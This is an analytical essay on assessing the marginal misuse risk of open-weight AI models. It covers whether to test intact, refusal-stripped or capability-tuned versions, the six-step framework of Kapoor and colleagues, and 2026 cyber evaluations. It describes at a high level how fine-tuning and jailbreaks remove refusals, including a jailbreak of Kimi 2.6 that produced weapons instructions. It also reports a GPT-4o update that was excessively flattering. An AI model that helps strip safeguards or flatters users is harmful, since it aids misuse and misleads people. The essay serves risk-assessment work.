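# Marginal-Risk Assessment of Open-Weight AI Models Whose Safeguards Can Be Removed

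## Open weights, refusals and the meaning of marginal risk

Marginal-risk assessment means judging how much harm the release of an AI model would add to the harm people can already do with web search, existing models and other tools. If anyone can download the model, it can be unclear which version to assess. Suppose a developer trains a language model to decline questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, confirms in testing that it declines them, and posts it online. Someone downloads a copy and trains it a little further, without teaching it any biology, and the copy answers the questions. A risk assessment of "the model" could be about the published version, which looks harmless on this topic, or the modified copy, which does not.

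### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, places model releases on a scale from closed to open. The scale starts with models that nobody outside the company can use and runs through chat apps and programming interfaces to services that let customers adapt a hosted model. Next come models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and finally releases that include the training data and code. Most developers of downloadable models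 publish only the weights, though people often call all such models "open source". For misuse, the important step is making the weights downloadable, because the developer no longer controls a copy once someone has downloaded it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A derivative is any model made by modifying a published one. Many derivatives are made for harmless uses, such as the versions for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking that Bengio and colleagues mention.

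Unlike all of these, a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and relies on prompts designed to get past the refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, spent a week manipulating the instructions given to Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model eventually produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Jailbreaks work on closed models too, so a refusal is never a guarantee, but open weights also let users remove the refusals permanently.

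### Why refusals come off and filters stay behind

Refusal training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. A person who has the weights can adjust them again, which can weaken refusals while leaving most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes erodes it by accident. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM family of open-weight models, produced the framework jointly, so the admission comes partly from a developer with an interest in open release.

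Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, go further. They argue that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. On this view, a developer can at best make removal onerous. "Removal effort" here means the money, data, skill and time someone needs to strip a safeguard and still have a useful model. A durable safeguard, which some researchers call tamper-resistant, is built into the weights and keeps working under further training up to a stated removal effort.

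In addition to refusals, developers of closed models use classifiers to screen inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse, and close accounts. These safeguards sit outside the weights, on machines the developer controls. CBS News reports that Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. A developer can't ban users of a downloaded model this way, because they don't need an account to run it. Casper and colleagues think it is valuable for developers to publish a filter alongside the weights, but note that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off.

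Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the same year and that people were downloading over 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way. Hosting sites can delete a listing, which deters casual users, but this does not remove copies already on private machines.

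Tse and colleagues find that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the direct risk among well-resourced actors. But they also divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and argue that what passes between these groups matters more than what any one group can do alone. A professional team can strip the refusals once and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download. Hugging Face already lists thousands of such copies under a single search term. So most users may need almost no effort or money to get a model without refusals, even where the first person to remove them needed a lot of both.

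### Marginal risk, absolute risk and uplift

Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors built their 2024 framework for judging open models around this idea. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. If a fraudster writes scam emails with a new open model, and would have written equally good ones with an old model, the emails count towards the new model's absolute risk but not its marginal risk.

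Counterfactual uplift is narrower than marginal risk and easier to measure. It is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the best alternative available to them. Estimating marginal risk from uplift also requires knowing how many people would attempt the task, how many of them lack a good alternative, and how well society's defences hold. Tse and colleagues similarly judge a release by the model's capabilities, the setting in which people use it, who might misuse it, and how resilient the receiving society is.

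Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends limiting the increase that AI causes rather than the total, which would include a great deal of crime unrelated to AI. It also cautions against stating the increase as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The increase should instead be stated in deaths, dollars or incidents. The paper calls this expressing the increase in "absolute" terms, which is an unfortunate word because a marginal risk counted in deaths is still a marginal risk.

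Marginal assessment can also miss a large rise in total risk, because each new model may be only slightly riskier than the models already out. If, for illustration, every release added 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total would rise by about 63% after ten releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason not to let open-weight releases depend on comparison with a developer's own previous open-weight release, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the problem to a frog in slowly heating water. I don't think either objection is fatal to marginal risk as a concept.

 

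Both do show that its size depends heavily on what the assessor subtracts.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Assessors find marginal risk by subtracting a baseline, which papers define differently. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the baseline is a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that tests of dangerous knowledge usually compare a model with internet search, explicitly or implicitly, and suggests that comparing it with other available language models could be more useful for a release decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if the baseline includes current AI systems, it is unclear whether a company should count its own systems or only its competitors'.

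A second use of "baseline" causes more trouble here. Experimenters who modify a model commonly call the unmodified original the baseline too, so the term can mean either the thing under assessment or the thing it is measured against. "The model showed no uplift over baseline" might mean that a modified copy did no better than the published model, that the published model did no better than web search, or that the published model did no better than last year's open model. A regulator could reasonably respond differently to each of these findings.

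Two separate terms avoid the confusion. The assessed version is the form of the released model that the assessor tests. The comparator is what the assessor measures it against: web search, an existing open model or a closed model, each in a stated form. The comparator's form matters too because a closed model with working filters is much less useful to a criminal than the same model after a successful jailbreak.

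The assessed version can take three forms:

- The intact release is the model as published, with its refusals working.
- The refusal-stripped version is a derivative that no longer refuses, but to which nobody has added any new skill.
- The capability-tuned version is a derivative that someone has trained further to be better at a dangerous task. OpenAI's name for deliberately building such a model, refusals removed and dangerous skill raised, in order to estimate the worst case is malicious fine-tuning.

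The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. If so, the larger the model, the less a test with safeguards in place would show about what it can do without them.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two choices matter. Suppose 20 of 100 testers complete a hazardous planning task with web search, 45 with an older open model already stripped of its refusals, and 50 with a refusal-stripped copy of the new model. Testers given the intact new model get refusals and fall back on search, so 20 succeed. An assessor could correctly report the new model's uplift as zero by comparing the intact release with search, 30 percentage points by comparing the stripped copy with search, or 5 points by comparing the stripped copy with the older stripped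 model.

On the first of these choices, Tse and colleagues argue that an assessor of an open-weight model should look at the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, whereas an assessor of a closed model can look at the system as the provider runs it. They still combine this pessimistic choice of version with a generous comparator, and consider an open model's added risk minimal if it only provides what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

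### How far open models trail closed ones

The choice matters more because it is becoming harder to assume that open models are too weak to be dangerous in any version. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That is weaker than showing that the models would help. But many of the added protections available to a closed developer depend on controlling access, so it matters how soon an open model of similar ability appears without them.

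*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag between open and closed models. For each major open release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By December the figure was 93 days, because the count continues until a better open model is released. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

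Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a similar average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability.

In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. That summer the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence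 because it rests on few simulated networks.

AISI tested the intact release, as defined above. Safeguards had little effect on the tests, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and a few repeat attempts overcame the refusals. AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance and says that it probably underestimates them slightly. A version tuned for capability might trail by less.

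A lag of a few months still means a real difference in ability at any given time. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a later open model. The gap may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimated lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, citing tighter access to chips and stronger defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). This is a trade-press forecast, and Raschka's December figures do not yet show a wider gap.

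Models that trail the frontier can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

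## The six-step framework for judging the risk of open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a method for working out how much misuse risk an open model adds. It was published in February 2024 and presented that July as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Apart from one small demonstration, it contains no experiments. Its 25 authors came from 16 organisations. Most were universities and non-profits, but some, including Meta and Hugging Face, publish or host open models.

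A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people adapt to their own uses. In the framework, a foundation model is open if its weights are widely available, so "open foundation model" means the same thing as "open-weight model".

### Five properties of open models

The method starts from five properties that set open models apart from closed ones:

- Access is broader, because a developer can hardly enforce limits on who gets the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA model in 2023 only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights soon leaked. Cost and lack of expertise may still keep some people out.
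- Users can customise the model more deeply. They can fine-tune it or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, whereas developers of closed models allow few such changes or none.
- Users can run the model on their own machines. A hospital can process patient records without sending them to the developer.
- The developer cannot withdraw the model once people have copies.
- The developer cannot see or moderate how people use the model. The exception is a company that hosts open models for customers and knows which ones it is running, since a developer could arrange some monitoring with it.

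These properties also produce the benefits of open release. More people get a say in what a model should refuse, research becomes easier to do and to repeat, and businesses can build on a model without depending on its developer. The paper qualifies some of these benefits. For example, researchers need the training data as well as the weights to trace a model's biases to their origin.

### The six steps

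The steps are adapted from threat modelling in computer security, in which an analyst sets out who might attack a system, how they would do it, and what obstacles they would face. An assessor applies the steps to one kind of misuse at a time, such as spear-phishing, which means sending scam emails tailored to a particular person.

1. Threat identification. The assessor names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and states who that would be and what resources they have. A lone scammer and a state agency would use a model differently.
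2. Existing risk. The assessor establishes how much of this harm happens without open models. For spear-phishing, that means how common such scams already are and how much damage they do.
3. Existing defences. The assessor describes what already limits the harm and how well it works, including technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as fraud law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. The assessor shows what open models add to the picture from steps 2 and 3. If email filters catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it, a model that writes scams adds little. It adds more if it lets people do something new, or produces more than the defences can handle.
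5. Ease of defending against new risks. The assessor estimates how defences could adapt, including with help from open models themselves.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The assessor writes down what the conclusion depends on, such as how quickly models improve, how cheap they become to run and how fast criminals adapt.

The paper illustrates the need for step 4 with biology. Open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. An assessor who considers only that fact will call the models dangerous, but may conclude the opposite on noticing that the same information is on the internet.

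Step 4 always involves a comparison, and the framework allows several comparators, including older technology such as web search, closed models, and hypothetical alternatives such as releasing the same model only through a programming interface. It doesn't specify which to prefer. It also has no formula for combining the steps, so the result is a verdict such as "low" or "considerable" rather than a number.

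### The audit of seven studies

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed whether earlier studies dealt with each step clearly, partially or not at all. They chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse: Hazell (2023) on spear-phishing, Seger and colleagues (2023) on cyberattacks, Musser (2023) on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues (2023) on bioweapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on voice-cloning scams, Lakatos (2023) on sexual images of people made without their consent, and Thiel and colleagues (2023) on child sexual abuse material.

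| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | Clear | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Disinformation | Clear | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Clear |
| Bioweapons | Clear | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
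| Voice-cloning scams | Clear | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Clear |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Clear | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Nearly all described a threat clearly, but four offered no evidence on marginal risk. Musser, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues reply that writing is probably a small part of the cost of a disinformation campaign, since the people behind it must also run fake accounts and get past moderators.

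The scores measure how complete an analysis is, not how dangerous the misuse is. Thiel and colleagues covered every step but found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also gave reasons to worry about growth. Most of the generated material came from versions of the open image model Stable Diffusion, and large numbers of realistic fakes would make it harder for police to find real children who need help.

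"Six of seven" is a weak basis for judging the whole research field because the authors picked the studies themselves, one for each misuse, and did not require that a study set out to compare open models with anything. They say that an incomplete score does not make a study wrong, only insufficient on its own to show that open models increase risk. The gap they identified has lasted, though. In 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models, and Casper and colleagues called the counterfactual risk of open models unclear.

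### Two worked cases

The authors applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse themselves and reached opposite verdicts. They describe both analyses as preliminary.

Automated vulnerability detection means using software to find security flaws in other software. The authors judged the marginal risk from open models to be low in this area. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input to see what breaks it. Defenders could run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw did not expose everything. The authors knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for it, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models. Google was using language models to improve its own fuzzing and to explain suspicious files. In their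 one demonstration, the authors gave ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 a short piece of code with a known memory error and asked what was wrong with it, and both models identified the error.

The paper's other case was digitally altered intimate imagery, for which it found considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older AI techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made the problem worse because users could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and anyone could then use the fine-tuned model without much skill. Several incidents had already harmed people. The models could run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread was not feasible. The paper considered it more realistic to act against models built for this purpose and against the sharing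 of the images, though anonymous and encrypted channels would limit the effect of new laws.

The verdicts differ partly because the same tool can help defenders in one case and not in the other. A company can run a vulnerability finder on its own code and fix the flaws before anyone attacks, but a woman whose face appears in a fake image gains no protection from having the image generator too. The older alternatives also differ, since skilled attackers already used automated tools, whereas faking an image in Photoshop took work and skill that put many people off.

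Marginal risk also depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. A company that runs a closed image service can block sexual images of real people because the request itself reveals the misuse. Requests for a closed language model to find flaws in code are harder to screen because defenders and attackers ask for the same thing. On that reasoning, opening the weights gives up a useful safeguard against abusive imagery but a much weaker one against vulnerability hunting.

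### Where removable safeguards enter

None of the six steps is about a model's own safeguards. The defences listed under step 3, such as spam filters and laws, are outside the model. The paper does discuss safeguards elsewhere. Under customisation, it says that users can fine-tune away an open model's alignment, including its refusals, and that a similar problem arises when developers let customers fine-tune closed models. In the imagery case, it calls the guardrails on open image models easy to circumvent. An appendix on the history of the debate describes how users quickly got around the filters that Stability AI had put on Stable Diffusion in 2022.

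Step 4 applies the same scepticism to closed models. Assessors should check how well a closed model's safeguards work instead of assuming that a closed release is safer. On these grounds, the audit faults both the cyberattack study and the bioweapons study for ignoring what people could do with a closed model after jailbreaking or fine-tuning it.

So an assessor has to consider that the comparator's safeguards may fail. Neither the main text nor the appendices contain a corresponding rule for the open model under assessment, so an assessor could complete every step by testing the intact release, the refusal-stripped version or the capability-tuned version. The closest thing to a rule is in the audit, which marks down the bioweapons study for not stating whether it assumed that current models could usefully be fine-tuned on biological data. This treats the choice of version as an assumption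 to disclose.

With no rule, the worked cases are inconsistent about whether they assess modified models. The verdict on imagery depends on fine-tuned derivatives, while the vulnerability demonstration used Llama 2 through a public chat service, with no sign of modification. This probably made little difference in 2024, because Llama 2 answered the question, but it would matter a great deal for a model that refused.

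The paper mentions durable safeguards only once, where it says that people would keep misusing the image models already released even if future ones had robust protections.

### Limits of the framework

Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework is not a complete basis for deciding whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the marginal risk, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. It covers known kinds of misuse and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. It can show where companies need to act together, such as image-model developers and social networks limiting abusive imagery, but it cannot make them cooperate. It also leaves out accidents and scenarios in which AI systems seize control, which Kapoor and colleagues call speculative.

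"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" recommends that policymakers consider further intervention once research shows that a marginal risk is significant. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on people who claim that a model is dangerous. That is a sensible default if the evidence arrives in time to act on it, but it is harder to defend for open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them if the evidence arrives late.

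### The vulnerability case with 2026 evidence

The authors' reasons no longer support their 2024 verdict of low marginal risk for vulnerability detection, because open models can do far more than they could then and the authors' assumptions about defenders have held up only in part. This does not establish that the risk is now high, since nobody has yet measured a rise in attacks.

In 2024, an open model could comment on a short piece of pasted code. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed what AI systems had since done with real software, grading each result by how much work was left to a person and how often the system was right. In April 2026, the Chrome project confirmed flaws found by an agent (a system that plans and carries out a task itself) running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. In October, 94.5% of the flaws reported by a system using the open-weight DeepSeek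 V4 Pro on a working codebase proved real. Older tools such as fuzzers raise many more false alarms, which experts then have to check. The review is a preprint, though, and AI agents did most of the collecting and scoring before two of the authors checked the results. Its finding that open models match expert accuracy comes mainly from the DeepSeek study.

#### How open and closed models compared in July 2026

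The July 2026 tests that put open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones included 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task and graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited someone technical but new to security, and eight required ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2 matched the older closed models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar cyber ability.

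The open models did worse on the simulated attack on a company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. The network also had no defenders responding to the attack, so a success there would be weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-guarded company.

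The open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, one full run at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts do not make up for a missing skill, but they help with tasks that a model completes only occasionally.

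Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI found that another open model, Kimi K3, was well behind the strongest closed ones. It reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The evaluators also tested it on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 did not manage to use any of them to run code of its choosing, while the strongest closed models did so with 20 on average.

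The evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results therefore show how far Kimi K3 was behind the closed models in raw ability. The practical gap would be smaller for a criminal without special access to the closed models.

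#### The assumptions about defenders

Kapoor and colleagues said their verdict assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best vulnerability-finding tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The assumption about access has failed for most defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its closed model Mythos Preview to selected partners because it was so good at finding flaws. Those partners had a head start of about four months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in mid-August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai then released the weights. According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic's comparison found that GLM-5.3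 produced complete attacks on browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. This is one benchmark run by a competitor of Z.ai, but it doesn't support the idea that defenders have better tools. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can now use roughly the same models as an attacker.

Defenders still have better access to their own systems, an advantage the 2024 paper pointed out. Lbath and colleagues counted entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and found that the total more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Entries that software makers filed about their own products rose 2.8 times, while those from outside researchers and similar groups rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from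 AI so far. The evidence is indirect, because fewer than 3% of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder.

Investment by defenders has been uneven. Three software makers that scanned their own code shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, only 5% to 26% led to fixes. The rate was 58% to 94% for carefully selected reports and for a scanning service that maintainers had built into their own workflow. The programmes differ in what they scan and how serious the flaws are, and fix rates for bulk reports were low before AI too, but AI makes bulk reports much easier to produce. In a sample of 1,417 flaws from a long-running disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

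Finding a flaw is also only the first step in defending against it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of keeping weights private, notes that a patch protects people only after someone has checked it, rolled it out and got users to adopt it. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues counted AI's help in finding flaws as a gain for defenders, and it still is. But fixing flaws and installing the fixes are now the slow part of defence, and they wrote little about either.

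The evidence on the balance between attack and defence is still thin. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Among flaws listed within 90 days of becoming public, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues note that attackers have used AI agents in confirmed incidents, but they found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to these agents. They suggest that defenders may have coped with the extra flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using these tools at scale. The 2026 figures for attacks cover only flaws published up to mid-July, before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so they cannot show what attackers have done with that model.

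## Which version to assess, and against what

Kapoor and colleagues do not specify which version of a model to test, but their first step is to identify who would misuse the model and what resources they have. From this, an assessor can usually work out which version those people would run and what they would use if the developer had never published the model.

### Matching the version to the person

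The intact release is the right version to test for most accidents and for casual misuse, because most people run a model unmodified, often inside somebody else's app. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (2023), Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar credited refusal training and related methods with largely stopping chatbots from producing bigoted text for users who had not asked for it. They thought the same methods worked against people who occasionally want to do something harmful, such as a teenager looking for bullying messages. Such people use finished products and have neither the time nor the expertise to install and modify an open model.

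Refusals also matter for material that is harmful however it is used. A follow-up essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, gives AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an example. An assessor who tested only modified copies would not learn whether the published model refuses to produce it.

Accidents can also happen in copies modified for harmless reasons. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its own notes and weaken the refusals without noticing, the kind of accidental erosion that Tse and colleagues describe. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected model but cannot make the clinic install it. An assessor interested in accidents should therefore also test a copy after ordinary fine-tuning. That copy doesn't exactly match any of the three assessed versions, because it has lost some of its refusals unintentionally.

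For deliberate misuse, the assessor should test the refusal-stripped version, even though most misusers could not make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but one person can remove them and share the result with everyone else. If an expert spent 40 hours stripping a model and 10,000 people downloaded it, the work would have taken about 15 seconds of expert time per user. In a pilot test, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that open-weight models altered in this way had almost no guardrails left.

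Testing only the intact release would also reward superficial safeguards, because a developer could bring the measured risk close to zero with refusal training that someone else can undo in minutes. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of modified models, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with such protections. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, trace part of the problem to evaluation practices designed largely for closed models, whose developers keep control of the version in use.

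The capability-tuned version is the relevant one for assessing risk from well-funded actors, who have the specialist data and computing power to teach a model more than it already knows. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI built such versions of them, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the experiments. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above those its developer advertised.

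Less skilled people can use a capability-tuned version too if its makers share it. A state weapons programme has good reason to keep its copy secret, but a criminal group might sell one, and Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight derivatives fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. So the assessor has to ask who could build the dangerous version and whether they would share it, which may matter much more than the skill of the eventual user.

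Assessors can report results for several versions of one model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing scores with and without safeguards for both closed and open models. For an open-weight model, the score with safeguards mostly applies to honest and casual users, and the score without them applies to people who set out to do harm.

### A worked example

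Assessors must choose a baseline as well as a version of the model. In an invented example, suppose they measure how many of 100 testers complete a dangerous planning task, using one tool at a time. With web search, 20 complete it. With the new open-weight model, none do when the model is intact, because it refuses everyone, and 40 do when its refusals are removed. With a rival open-weight model that is already available, 10 do when the model is intact, because it refuses less reliably, and 38 do when its refusals are removed.

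| Assessed version of the new model | Comparator | Calculation | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Web search | Testers fall back on search: 20 − 20 | 0 |
| Refusal-stripped | Web search | 40 − 20 | 20 |
| Refusal-stripped | Intact rival, with no web search | 40 − 10 | 30 |
| Refusal-stripped | Refusal-stripped rival | 40 − 38 | 2 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the rows apply to different people. The gain of 0 applies to someone who would never look for a stripped copy. The gain of 20 applies to a determined misuser if the rival model didn't exist. The gain of 30 applies to almost nobody, because it requires someone who has no internet connection and can get a stripped copy of the new model but not of the rival. The gain of 2 applies to a determined misuser who can already download the stripped rival.

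#### Compare with the best alternative the person has

A misuser doesn't have to use the tool that the experimenter picked as a comparator. They will use whatever works best, so the gain from a release is:

gain = score with the new model − highest score among the alternatives available to that person

If a person could use either web search, which scores 20, or the intact rival, which scores 10, the assessment subtracts the higher score from the new model's 40, so the gain is 20 instead of 30. When the new model scores below the best alternative, the gain is zero, because people can ignore the new model.

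The difference between what a model can do and what a criminal can get from it matters most when the comparator is a closed model. Tse and colleagues suggest basing the depth of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for models well below that level. Suppose there is no rival open model, and the best closed model scores 60 with its safeguards off but only 15 for a criminal who keeps running into filters and account bans. A new open model that scores 40 looks well below the best closed model. But the criminal's best alternative is web search, which scores 20, so the new model gives them a 20-point gain.

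A release can also change the comparator. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If that raised the criminal's score with the closed model from 15 to 30, the release would have caused the increase, but testing only the new model would not reveal it.

People also combine tools. For example, web search and the rival model with its safeguards removed might together get 44 testers through the task, and adding the new model might raise this to 45. The fairest experiment gives one group all the existing tools and another group the same tools plus the new model. Scoring each tool separately takes less work but only approximates this comparison.

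#### Strip the comparator if the new model is stripped

Anyone who can download a stripped copy of the new model can usually download a stripped copy of the older rival too. Comparing the stripped new model with the intact rival therefore overstates the gain from the new release, because some of that gain comes from removing refusals, which people could already do with the rival. Comparing stripped copies of both models reduces the gain from 20 to 2.

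The same reasoning applies to capability-tuned versions. Suppose specialist training adds 15 points to either open model, so the new one scores 55 and the rival 53. Comparing the tuned new model with a rival that has only had its safeguards removed gives 55 − 38 = 17, but 15 of those points come from the training, which the same team could have applied to the rival. The comparator should get the same extra training on the same budget.

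This rule is a special case of comparing with the best alternative, and it stops applying when one model is much harder to strip than the other. If removing the rival's refusals took more training than a misuser could afford, and nobody had published a stripped copy, the rival would stay at 10 for that misuser. The best alternative would again be web search, and the gain would go back up to 20. An assessor who assumes that the comparator can be stripped therefore needs evidence that people have stripped it or could do so cheaply.

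Both rules tend to shrink the measured gain, which makes it harder to detect. If 100 people tried the task with each stripped model and 40 and 38 of them succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +16 points. That range includes both no gain and a gain large enough to worry about. Detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five would take more than 9,000 people in each group. A finding of "no significant uplift over the stripped rival" can therefore be due simply to a small trial.

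### Objections to testing modified versions

Narayanan and colleagues argue that refusal training was never a viable defence against serious adversaries. A government can train its own model, and a scammer or a terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open one. They thought that the open models available in 2023 were already more than sufficient for disinformation and scams. They advised assuming that models without refusals exist and defending the things attackers target, such as social media and software. On this view, the removal of a new model's refusals is expected and no great cause for alarm.

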